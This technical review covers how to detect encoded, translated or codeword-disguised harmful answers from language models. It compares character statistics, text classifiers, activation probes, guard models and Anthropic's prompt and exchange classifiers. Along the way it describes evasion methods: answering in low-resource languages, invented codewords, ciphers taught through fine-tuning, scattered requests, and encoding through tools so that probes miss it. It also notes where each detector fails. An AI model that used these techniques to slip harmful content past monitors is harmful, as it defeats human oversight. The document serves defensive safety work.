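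Small models and languages with less training text give more cause for concern. For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), translators put a standard set of 100 harmful prompts into seven African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in English and 58% in Yoruba. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 2% and 7%. Across all the models tested and a wider set of prompts, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in African languages, but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. Off-target answers made up most of the difference, often because the model had not understood the question. Better models will understand more of these prompts, so some of the off-target answers could become harmful.

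In all of these experiments, the request itself was in the low-resource language. Someone who asks in English for an answer in Zulu doesn't benefit from this weakness, because the model reads the request in English. In that case, the Zulu only helps the answer get past the filter.

### From a language label to a decision

A filter can combine these checks as follows:

1. Identify the language of each passage of a few sentences, not just of the whole answer. If the confidence is low or two identifiers disagree, record the language as unknown, never as English.
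2. Compare it with the language of the prompt.
3. Look it up on a list of languages in which the builder has measured the harm filter's true-positive and false-positive rates.
4. If the language is on the list, use the filter normally. Otherwise, translate the answer, escalate it to a stronger reviewer or refuse to show it.

A mismatch between the languages of the prompt and the answer is a weak signal, because translation requests and language lessons also produce one, and an attacker can avoid it by writing the whole conversation in Zulu. A mismatch can justify a closer look, but the list should determine whether the ordinary filter is enough.

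Translating an answer into English lets an English filter check it and, if this works, avoids refusing people who speak the language. But they have to wait longer, because a translator needs whole sentences, and the translator's mistakes can affect them. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) describes a joking complaint that meant roughly "you've scared me off from dating". Machine translation turned it into "You made me hate girls", which a model then flagged as hate speech.

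Some languages may be beyond the translator's ability. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, another language of Malawi, because its translated conversations had an average quality score of 0.38 out of 100, compared with more than 92 for every other language. They translated from English, whereas a filter needs translation into English, which could be better or worse. If the translator is a general model, it may also refuse to translate the text a filter most needs to read. Akinode and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to translate harmful prompts. A builder should escalate an answer when the model refuses to translate it, rather than treat it as clean.

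Escalation means sending the answer to a larger model or a person. Larger models are usually better judges, but still unreliable. Akinode and colleagues asked models to label answers as harmful, refused or off-target, and compared the labels with those of native speakers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on 80% of Swahili answers and 57% of Amharic ones. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, agreed on only 60% of Amharic answers. Agreement on harm alone may be higher, since some disagreements are probably between "refused" and "off-target". Human reviewers who know a low-resource language are scarce, and its speakers would wait longer than English speakers and have strangers read more of their conversations.

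Refusing all answers in a low-resource language is the simplest choice but the hardest on its speakers, because it blocks every recipe and piece of medical advice along with every harmful answer. Models are now quite willing to help in these languages. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A filter that rejected whole languages would undo this progress to stop a few attackers. Refusal is easier to defend when the user has been writing in English, can have the answer in English instead, and has no apparent reason to want it in Zulu.

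Letting everything through also leaves speakers with less protection from harmful answers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-flagging and under-protection both happen because filters classify a text by its surface instead of by what it does. They tested five open systems on hateful and harmless messages in eleven languages, and 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Moving the threshold can't fix this, since it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

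Sabadin and colleagues also warn that if a developer reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. The smallest PolyGuard model wrongly flagged fewer safe answers in Burmese (18.1%) than in English (24.9%), but its AUC of 0.43 in Burmese shows that it could not tell harmful answers from safe ones in that language. A developer has to measure false negatives as well as false positives in each language before adding it to the list.

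## Training classifiers on text and on internal activations

Counting characters, letters or tokens works when the builder has chosen the right clue in advance. A trained classifier learns clues from examples of encoded and ordinary answers, and it can combine many weak ones. Its input can be the text of an answer or, in the case of a probe, the activations of the model writing it. Probes are most promising for disguises such as acrostics and codewords, which leave few traces in the text. Both kinds of classifier can score almost perfectly on encodings from their training data, so their results on unfamiliar encodings matter more.

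### Building the training data

A language model can produce labelled examples without anyone having to label them by hand. The builder asks it an ordinary question, then asks the same question with an added instruction to encode a message and append it to the answer. If the question is when a museum opens, one answer gives the opening hours and the other gives the same hours followed by "meet at noon" in a cipher. The builder labels each answer according to the instruction that produced it. Revankar and colleagues made 100 to 200 examples this way for each of nine encoding families. On Qwen-7B, a small Chinese open model, 100 encoded examples per family were enough for an AUC above 0.97 on unfamiliar encodings, and the gains levelled off at 200 to 300.

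Pairing stops the topic from giving away the label, but the two answers still differ in other ways. For example, the one with an appended message is longer, which a builder can correct by adding an unencoded message of similar length to the ordinary answer. Even a modest difference in length can distort results. Zhang and colleagues studied safety classifiers using harmful prompts that averaged 86 characters and harmless ones that averaged 74, and length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.654. Llama Guard 3's activations appeared to reveal harmful content under 17 of 19 disguises in a standard significance test, but under only six in a test that allowed for length.

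The prompts differ as well, since only one of them asks for encoding. A classifier that receives the prompt, directly or through the model's activations, may learn to recognise the request instead of the encoded answer. The ordinary examples should therefore include some prompts that mention encoding without asking for it, such as a question about who invented Morse code.

The builder also has to check that the model encoded the message, ideally by decoding it. Labelling a refusal or nonsense as "encoded" teaches the classifier to flag the wrong text. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) dropped two of the stronger ciphers from their benchmark because their models could not write harmful answers in them.

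The ordinary examples need to include difficult ones: program code, file hashes, chemical formulas, price tables, acrostic poems and text in many languages. If they are all conversational English, the classifier may learn that anything full of digits is encoded. How to label a cipher lesson depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to find encoding should label it as encoded and leave harm to another check, while one meant to find concealment should label it as ordinary. Either rule can work if the builder applies it to every example.

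### Why the test must leave out whole families

If base64 appears in both the training and test data, a high score may only show that the classifier has learned base64. An attacker can make up a new code, so the test should include encodings that the classifier has never met. The usual method is to hold out one encoding family at a time:

1. Remove every example of one family from the training data.
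2. Train the classifier on the other families and on ordinary answers.
3. Test it on the removed family and on ordinary answers it has not seen.
4. Repeat for each family, then report the mean AUC and the worst.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the activations of four language models, using 18 datasets. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, on a scale of 100, on new examples from the training datasets than on a dataset left out of training. Part of the reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from reached 96.6% accuracy. A classifier for encoded text may therefore learn to tell sources apart instead of detecting encoding if its encoded and ordinary examples come from different sources.

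The test messages should also be new to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues first trained their classifiers on plaintext prompts and tested them on encoded versions of the same prompts. The best AUC was 0.985, but it fell to 0.845 when the classifier had not seen the encoded prompts in plaintext, so it had partly been recognising familiar prompts.

Holding out a family of encodings is a weak test of generalization if the training data includes a similar family. Youstra and colleagues, for example, trained on messages hidden in the first word of each line of verse and tested on messages hidden in the last word. This tests whether a detector can handle a small change to a known method, but not a completely new method. Anyone evaluating a detector should therefore ask for the list of families as well as the scores.

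### Text classifiers on unfamiliar encodings

Revankar and colleagues used nine families of encoding: a keyed letter shift, hexadecimal, letters reordered by columns, phonetic substitution, acrostics, synonym chains, retellings as a story, messages carried by the text's positive or negative tone, and messages carried by word lengths. They held out each family in turn and compared several detectors on answers from Qwen-7B.

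The simplest text classifier used word counts. It gave each word *w* in an answer the value

count of *w* in the answer × log(*N* / *N_w*)

where *N* is the number of answers in the training data and *N_w* is the number that contain *w*. This reduces the influence of words that appear everywhere. Logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, then learned a weight for each word and added up the results. Such a classifier learns nothing about strings that never occur in its training data, so it is badly placed to recognise hexadecimal when hexadecimal is the family left out.

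For the second text classifier, the researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small Microsoft model that uses the context around each word. For the third classifier, they fed each finished answer back into Qwen-7B, averaged the activations from the last quarter of its layers, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. They also tested perplexity and six character statistics: length, character entropy, and the shares of letters, digits, capitals and special characters.

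| Detector | What it reads | Mean AUC | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Finished answer | 0.518 | not given |
| Six character statistics | Finished answer | 0.816 | not given |
| Word counts | Finished answer | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Finished answer | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-7B as a reader | Finished answer | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| Probe | Qwen-7B's activations while it writes | 0.997 | 0.983 |

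Word counts did no better than six simple statistics, which suggests that vocabulary carries over poorly from one encoding to another. More surprisingly, as the text classifiers became more sophisticated, their mean AUC rose from 0.818 to 0.890, but their result on the worst family (last column) fell from 0.552 to 0.084. Choosing a classifier by mean AUC alone would therefore select the one with the lowest worst-family result.

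On the word-length code, the classifier's AUC was 0.084, far worse than guessing. An encoded answer outscored an ordinary one in only 8.4% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give 0.916, so the classifier had found a real difference, but it had learned from the other eight families to treat that difference as a sign of ordinary text. A developer would know to reverse the scores only if they knew which code to expect. The fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.986 on the same code, so the text did contain usable evidence of it. DeBERTa did worst on a different family, phonetic substitution, where it scored 0.295.

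The paper's introduction cites only two results for text-based methods, 0.295 for DeBERTa and 0.518 for perplexity. This makes text classifiers look weaker than they are, because DeBERTa's mean was 0.846. That mean is still too low for a filter that handles heavy traffic, and a deployer can't know in advance whether the next encoding will resemble the best family or the worst.

### How a probe scores an answer

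A language model turns each token into a long list of activations and revises the list at every layer. In Qwen-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *hₜ* is the list for token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant, then

*zₜ* = *w* · *hₜ* + *b*

*sₜ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*))

The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A token with activations of 0.2 and 0.9 would have a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

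Single tokens are noisy, so Revankar and colleagues average the scores over five neighbouring tokens and take the highest average in the answer. They flag the answer if it exceeds 0.307, a threshold that 98.5% of a sample of 500 ordinary answers stayed below. Suppose the first nine tokens score

0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.50, 0.10

The first five token scores average 0.20. After the sixth token, the latest five average 0.33, and the probe can raise an alarm before the model has finished writing. The highest five-token average is 0.56. A single score of 0.9 among four zeros would average 0.18 and would not trigger an alarm. Averaging also improves detection because the evidence is spread across the whole answer. When the researchers scored only the last token, AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.76.

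Anyone copying the method has to rescale the raw activations first, exactly as Revankar and colleagues did. They scale each token's list of activations to the same overall magnitude, then adjust each of the 3,584 positions for its typical value and spread. When they removed either step, the probe flagged between 83% and 97% of ordinary questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, compared with none with both in place.

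Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole answers while the probe scores individual tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in probes for harmful content. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring passage during training, which encouraged them to react to single technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues average over 16-token windows and train on the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows, so one word has less influence. This change, together with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. A probe for encoded text could have the same weakness as the earlier probes if it learned to react to the word "base64".

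How well a probe works also depends on which activations it reads. Many probes read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. He et al. found that the separate outputs of a layer's components often worked better, by as much as 12 percentage points on one of their measures. The best component varied with the model and the subject, so anyone building a probe has to test several.

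### The probe on unfamiliar encodings

Revankar and colleagues repeated the held-out test on eight open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probe's mean AUC was at least 0.997 on seven of them and 0.975 on the eighth, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's lower mean came almost entirely from three families that hide a message in natural-looking prose: synonym chains (0.892), acrostics (0.873) and retellings as a story (0.762). The probe's AUC for letter shifts, hexadecimal and column reordering was at least 0.998 on every model.

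These results are strong for a linear formula, and they suggest that models represent many kinds of encoding in a similar way. Other findings in the paper support this. The average differences in activations between encoded and ordinary answers pointed in broadly similar directions across families. A simpler detector that only measured how closely an answer followed the combined direction reached 0.971 on Qwen-7B and 0.949 on Mistral-7B. The paper calls this version "zero-shot" and free of labelled training data, but finding the direction still requires sets of encoded and ordinary answers.

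The direction also seems to play some part in producing the encoding, though the evidence comes from very few examples. When the researchers subtracted it from Qwen-7B's activations during writing, the number of correctly encoded messages fell from ten out of ten to seven, while six ordinary answers stayed coherent.

It is less certain that the probe outperforms the text classifiers because it detects the act of encoding. A model's activations during writing depend on the prompt as well as the answer, and in the training pairs only the encoded version had a prompt that asked for encoding. A probe that recognised only the request could therefore do well on all nine families. The comparison with Qwen-7B as a reader does not rule this out, because the reader received the finished answer without the request. It trailed the probe by 9.4 points when both used the same prompt format, and some of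 that gap may come from the missing context, which a text classifier could also use if it read the prompt.

However, the probe can't be detecting only the request, because it responds much more strongly when the model actually encodes something. In a later test, the researchers made 1,266 attempts to get encoded passwords and similar data out of models, and Qwen-14B produced an encoded answer in only 35 of them. The probe separated those 35 from ordinary answers perfectly, but its AUC over all the attempts was 0.640. This implies an AUC of about 0.63 for the 1,231 attempts that produced no encoded answer, which is not far above guessing, although their prompts contained the same kind of request.

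*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) provides separate evidence that activations can reveal information hidden in text. It fine-tuned models to hide secrets in their answers, using schemes that made the secrets harder to recover from the text. Under most of these schemes, linear probes on the activations of one model, Llama-8B, could still recover individual bits of the secret with high accuracy. These probes required the defender to know the scheme, so the result is better evidence that the activations contain the secret than that probes can find an unknown code.

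### Injected instructions and agents

The controlled pairs make the task easier than it is in practice. Revankar and colleagues therefore tested the probe on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. Each injection was meant to make the model answer in one of eight encodings, including base64, hexadecimal, ROT13, reversed text and spaced-out letters. The ordinary answers came from two public collections of instructions. The probe's AUC was 0.969 on Qwen-7B, 0.942 on Qwen-1.5B and 0.928 on Mistral-7B. It was 0.640 on Qwen-14B, mostly because of attacks that the model did not carry out.

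The classifier's AUC is 0.969, but at the threshold where the two error rates are equal on Qwen-7B, it misses 9.7% of encoded answers and flags 9.7% of ordinary ones. The miss rate may be tolerable, but the false-positive rate is too high. The paper also reports a true-positive rate of 97% at a false-positive rate of 1% for this model. That can't describe the same curve, so a builder should not rely on it.

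Simple methods should also do well here, because most of these encodings change the text in obvious ways. The share of digits in the answer had an AUC of 0.874 by itself. The paper compares the probe with single statistics and pattern matching, but not with a combination of decoding, letter-pair scores and token counts. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the probe adds for base64 or ROT13.

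The agent test was harder. A Qwen-7B agent with access to the web, email, files, code and other services was given 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. The generation-time probe had an AUC of 0.677 and caught 31 of the attacks. According to the paper, the model refused another 27, which leaves 23 that succeeded without detection. Many of the attacks called for the agent to encode the message with a programming tool. The model then writes an instruction to the tool instead of encoding the message itself, so the probe has little to find. This seriously limits the probe's use on agents, but matters less for a chat service in which the model has no tools.

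To catch these cases, the researchers took a second reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This reading alone had an AUC of 0.913, and combining the two readings gave 0.918, the paper's headline result. Both figures depend mainly on how the model processed the prompt, so neither should count as evidence about detecting encoded answers.

The second reading also shows how easily a probe can appear more accurate than it is. In a preliminary test with 40 prompts, it separated attacks from harmless tasks perfectly even at the model's input layer, where a token's activations depend only on that token. It could do this because the attacks and the harmless tasks ended in different words. When the researchers gave them the same ending, AUC at the input layer fell to 0.500. The later layers still averaged 0.977 after the researchers also controlled for whether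 the prompt contained passwords.

### False positives on harmless encoding tasks

The probe flagged none of 1,489 answers to prompts from public safety tests and none of 300 mathematics problems, so it does not flag all difficult or unusual text. A harder test used 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining base64, writing an acrostic or using a programming library for encoding. The false-positive rate was 0% on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and 100% on Phi-3.5.

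Even the result for Qwen-7B leaves some doubt. Zero alarms in 46 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the highest-scoring task reached 0.264, close to the threshold of 0.307. In a smaller test in the same paper, the probe fired on a set of five harmless writing tasks with constraints, such as acrostics, and on a set of five explanations of encoding. The sets averaged 0.76 and 0.72, compared with 0.81 for malicious encoding. The two tests can't both be typical of harmless encoding tasks.

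Revankar and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the models themselves. If a model represents explaining base64 and encoding a password in the same way, no linear probe can separate them. Phi-3.5 may do this, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The ordinary half of the training data consisted of answers to ordinary questions, so the probe wasn't trained to distinguish discussing an encoding from using one. Retraining with harmless encoding tasks among the ordinary examples would be a fairer test, and Revankar and colleagues recommend it for Phi-3.5. On Mistral-7B, including 200 explanations of encoding when setting the threshold brought the false-positive rate below 5%.

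Some of these alarms are correct in a sense, since acrostics and most base64 lessons do contain encoded text. The probe works for an operator who only wants to know whether encoding took place, but its alarms make it unusable on Phi-3.5 if each one blocks an answer.

### Moderation tools, prompted judges and probes on encoded prompts

Someone building a detector without training data could give the text to an existing safety tool or ask a general language model to judge it. Youstra and colleagues compared both options against a probe, but they tested them on harmful prompts rather than encoded answers. They were studying a service that lets customers fine-tune a company's model. An attacker can use harmless text to teach the model a cipher, then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher.

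The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B for seven ciphers and for several ordinary purposes. Their probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt. The moderation tool was from OpenAI, and the prompted judge was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024. They also asked each fine-tuned model to judge the prompts. The table shows the share of harmful encoded prompts that each method flagged.

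| How the prompt is encoded | Moderation tool | Prompted Claude | Fine-tuned model as judge | Probe | Seen in the probe's training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters as ASCII numbers | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Letter substitution, two keys | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997–0.998 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Letter substitution, third key | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.968 | Only the other keys |
| Letters as positions in a keyed grid | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 | No |
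| First word of each line of verse | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Last word of each line of verse | 0.002 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.993 | Only the first-word version |

The moderation tool was useless on all seven. Claude made no errors on the ciphers that produce visible gibberish but missed more than half of the messages hidden in the first words of verse. Its instructions were to look for encoded content and answer "unsafe" if it had any doubt, which explains much of this pattern. It could reject ciphertext without decoding it, but harmless-looking verse gave it less reason for doubt. A newer model would probably notice more of the messages hidden in verse.

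The probe's advantage was therefore limited to verse. On letter substitution with a new key, it missed 3.2% of the prompts, while Claude missed none. But on ordinary fine-tuned models, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.996 on each of seven test sets, while Claude's was 0.830 on one set and between 0.976 and 0.997 on the other six.

The cipher tests contained no harmless prompts, so none of these scores shows that a method can tell harmful encoded prompts from harmless ones. A probe that flagged every encoded prompt would score 1.000 on every cipher test. That would be acceptable for a detector of encoding, but Youstra and colleagues describe their probe as a detector of harm, and these scores can't show which it is. The researchers also found that training on harmful plaintext alone was not enough. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved performance on unfamiliar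 ciphers, and adding more families improved it further.

A probe for harmful content also works well only if the model understands the code. He et al. trained a probe on ordinary text with Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on inputs in five ciphers. Its AUC was about 0.60 when the model could not read the ciphers. After they fine-tuned the model to use them, the same probe reached up to 0.9885, close to its 0.999 on plaintext. The probe may therefore miss prompts in a code the model can't read, but the result is encouraging for detecting harmful answers, because a model must be able to use a code to write a useful answer in it.

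General guard models do badly on the same kind of input. Beyond the base64 and hexadecimal results described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts in any of 12 ciphers and encodings. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested a version of Llama Guard at two points in the process. They asked GPT-4o to decrypt harmless texts, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers, and counted how many it decrypted exactly.

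| Text in a Caesar cipher | No guard | Llama Guard reads the ciphertext | Llama Guard reads the decrypted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Harmful instruction | 76% | 73% | 7% |
| Harmful answer | 95% | 93% | 23% |

Filtering based on the ciphertext made almost no difference, but filtering based on the decrypted text stopped most of the harmful material without reducing the share of harmless text that came through. Results in Morse code were similar. Maskey and colleagues count the blocked instructions as over-refusal because decrypting a harmful question is not the same as answering it, though an operator may disagree.

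The decrypted text was GPT-4o's answer, so the last column measures how well Llama Guard judges plaintext answers. The experiment did not test Llama Guard on encoded answers. It does show that the guard can be nearly useless on ciphertext and fairly effective after something else decodes the text, which fits the gains Yang and colleagues got from decoding prompts first.

Maskey and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter. It detected the Caesar cipher but also blocked innocent uses, cutting correct decryptions of harmless Caesar text from 90% to 10%. It had no such effect on Morse code, where 90% of the harmless texts still got through. Morse code, like binary text, uses few symbols, which are probably easy for a language model to predict.

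### When access to the model is worth having

A business that buys access to a closed model cannot probe its activations. It could run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's activations instead, but this resembles the setup that scored 0.890 on average and 0.084 on the worst family.

For those with access to a model's internal activations, a probe takes little compute to run. He and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning the same model as a separate classifier added about 90 million and required running a second model over the conversation. On a measure that gives extra weight to low false-positive rates, the probe roughly matched the fine-tuned classifier on biological weapons (82.15% against 82.40%), beat it on chemical weapons (76.33% against 66.39%) and did worse on a more general set of high-stakes conversations (66.50% against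 74.00%). These results are for detecting harm rather than encoded text, but they suggest that a probe won't necessarily beat a good text classifier. Some developers already run probes in production, usually alongside other classifiers.

For base64, hexadecimal and simple ciphers, the probe's extra accuracy is a weak reason to seek access to a model's activations. Decoding and letter statistics already work well on them, need only the text and transfer between models. Access would be most valuable for detecting messages hidden in natural prose. On Qwen-7B's acrostics and synonym chains, DeBERTa had AUCs of 0.820 and 0.794, while the probe reached 0.999 on both. Few other methods come close. But the benefit is also least dependable for these messages, since the probe scored only 0.873 and 0.892 on the same two families with Mistral-7B.

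A probe is also specific to one model because its weights refer to that model's activations, so a new model needs new training data and a new threshold. Fine-tuning is less of a problem, since the probes of both Youstra and colleagues and He and colleagues kept working on fine-tuned versions that were not in their training data. Revankar and colleagues tested eight small models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how a probe would perform on a much larger current model. Their tests against attackers who know about the probe, covered below, are also limited to small models.

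Before relying on a probe, an operator should test it on harmless encoding tasks with the exact model it will monitor. Revankar and colleagues estimate that this test takes a few hours on a GPU.

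## Judging the answer together with the prompt

A probe can use the prompt as well as the answer, and so can a text classifier that receives both. This matters most for invented codes, because the key is usually in the prompt.

### One answer with two meanings

Suppose a filter receives this answer:

"Water the tulips by the greenhouse and bring compost."

None of the text measurements described so far would flag this sentence. All nine words are in the dictionary. Chi-squared for its 44 letters is about 10, well below the average of 25 for English. Even if a tokenizer splits three of the words in two and counts the full stop separately, the sentence has 13 tokens and 4.1 characters per token, above Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds, which are all below 3. If the user asked what to do in the garden this afternoon, the filter should let it through.

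Now suppose the user is planning a surprise party for a sister who can see the user's phone. The prompt asks the model to write "water" for "meet", "the tulips" for "at noon", "greenhouse" for "town hall" and "compost" for "cake", and then to tell the guests the plan. With that key, the answer means "Meet at noon by the town hall and bring cake."

A detector that receives the prompt can identify the four expressions that the prompt gives new meanings and find all four in the answer. It can then put the original words back and pass the plaintext to a harm filter, which should not flag text about a party. In practice the detector has to be a language model, because users can explain a code in any wording, by example or over several messages. A short program could do the same job if every prompt contained a neat list of codewords.

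The example also shows why a better answer-only detector wouldn't solve the problem. If a test set contains this sentence twice, once with the gardening question and once with the party prompt, an answer-only detector must give both copies the same score. On a test set made entirely of such pairs, any answer-only detector would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, regardless of its size or training.

Real codes are often less perfect than this. If the message continued "get the compost with chocolate icing", a careful reader would suspect that "compost" meant something else. Long coded answers are more likely to contain an odd phrase like this, so an answer-only classifier may catch some of them, but it can't be relied on to catch short ones.

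A detector that reads the prompt still needs the part of the conversation that contains the key. The user may have explained the code ten messages earlier or in an uploaded document, rather than in the latest message. If the user taught the model a cipher through fine-tuning, as in the attacks that Youstra and colleagues studied, the key may not appear in the conversation at all.

### Blocking the code before the model uses it

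Anthropic's first system, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, judged prompts and answers separately. It dealt with invented codes mainly by trying to stop users from setting them up. Its prompt classifier was a language model fine-tuned to complete a fixed sentence labeling the conversation harmful or not harmful.

The published instructions for the chemical-weapons version tell the classifier to return a "harmful" verdict if the conversation requests or provides information useful for causing widespread harm with chemicals, or if the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the content. The classifier should also flag any conversation so obscure that it is completely unintelligible.

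Under these rules, the party prompt should be blocked even though the party is harmless. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a system whose answer classifier never sees the prompt, since that classifier may miss a code that gets past the prompt check. But the rules can also block harmless requests from people such as novelists who want to teach a model an invented language or teachers who are writing a cipher puzzle. These people probably account for little of the traffic on a general chat service, but a company that sells educational software could have many such users and should measure the false-positive rate on their requests before adopting the rules.

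Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers on text written by language models. They began with what they call a constitution, a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests wrote questions and answers in each category, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then created variations by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.

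A translated or disguised example keeps its original label, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. More kinds of transformation generally raised the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Adding harmless examples written from the permitted categories also improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included a pool of other harmless text.

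### Scoring an answer token by token

The answer classifier is a language model with an extra layer that turns its activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based only on the part written so far.

During training, every token in an answer has the same label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If *sₜ* is the score at token *t*, the classifier's prediction at that point is

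*pₜ* = (1 − ω) *sₜ* + ω max(*s*₁, …, *sₜ*)

The training penalty at each token is −log *pₜ* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *pₜ*) for a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues sum these penalties over the answer and add a smaller term for predicting the next token, to discourage the model from fitting the labels too closely. The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

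Suppose the first three tokens score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. At the third token, the prediction is 0.2 if ω is 0, 0.4 if ω is 0.5, and 0.6 if ω is 1. Setting ω to 1 matches how the filter works in use, where a threshold of 0.5 would stop the answer at the second token regardless of later scores. But with ω at 1, only the highest-scoring token receives a correction, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues introduce the maximum gradually.

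The classifier can store its calculations for earlier tokens, so scoring the next one takes little extra work. Completing a fixed sentence, as the prompt classifier does, was more accurate for answers too, but the extra layer made it simpler to check text as it streams to the user.

Sharma and colleagues also checked how often harmful text would reach the screen before an alarm, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.70%. When only the answer classifier raised an alarm, they cut the answer off at the token that triggered it and had a language model judge the truncated answer. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. A builder should count such cases as misses when reporting a true-positive rate for a streaming filter.

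### Held-out jailbreaks

The main automated test used 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques and text transformations that Sharma and colleagues had left out of the training data, including some new jailbreaks and some designed to defeat classifiers. The system blocked 95% of the attempts with both classifiers, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

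This is a strong result for unfamiliar attacks, but it covers jailbreaks in general. The attacks drew on ciphers and translation, but also on rewording and many other methods, so 95% can't be taken as the detection rate for encoded answers. Answers in base64 and answers in codewords would also pose quite different problems for the same classifier. Sharma and colleagues had a language model convert disguised answers into plain English before another model graded them. Without this step, a successful encoded attack could have counted as a failure.

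The test was also harder for the prompt classifier than for the answer classifier. Sharma and colleagues held out ways of disguising the prompt, but the resulting answers may not have differed much from those in training. The answer classifier did better on the held-out set. They suggest that many of these jailbreaks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. Tests of detectors for encoded answers should therefore hold out encodings of the answer as well as styles of prompt.

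The classifiers refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations (0.38%) from Anthropic's chat service and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The false-positive rate was much higher on specialised material. The classifiers flagged 26.05% of the very hard chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.50% of the chemistry questions in an easier test.

Results from an earlier version of the system give some idea of what each classifier contributed. On a sample of prompts from the bug-bounty programme, attacks succeeded about one time in seven against the model alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that it could tell attacks from normal use.

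### The exchange classifier

Further testing found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that some attackers had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, or answer in metaphors and riddles. Others scattered pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking prompt and had the model put them together. Anthropic attributes part of the weakness to judging prompts and answers separately when the attack depended on a link between them.

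The rule against teaching the model a code is easiest to apply when the prompt sets one up openly, as the party prompt does. A request for a riddle or an extended metaphor can set up a code without saying so, and a filter can't block all such requests without also blocking a lot of ordinary creative writing. The answer may look just as innocent. If one classifier checks only the prompt and another checks only the answer, neither may find enough evidence to cross its threshold.

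The exchange classifier that replaced the pair works in two steps:

1. Before the model answers, the classifier reads the prompt and can block it, as the old prompt classifier did.
2. As the model writes, the classifier reads the answer in batches of tokens and judges each batch in the light of the prompt and everything written so far.

In the party example, a classifier that misses the code in the prompt has a second chance to catch it when it compares "tulips" and "compost" in the answer with the meanings the user gave them. Scattered requests also often become easier to detect at this stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that the model's answer often reassembles the pieces in a cipher-like form, which the classifier has learned to block.

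The exchange classifier is the same fine-tuned model as the prompt classifier, with no extra training for this job. It continues past the prompt into the answer. A builder who already has a good prompt classifier can try the same thing without collecting new training data, although examples of codes that only make sense with their prompts might well improve the exchange classifier.

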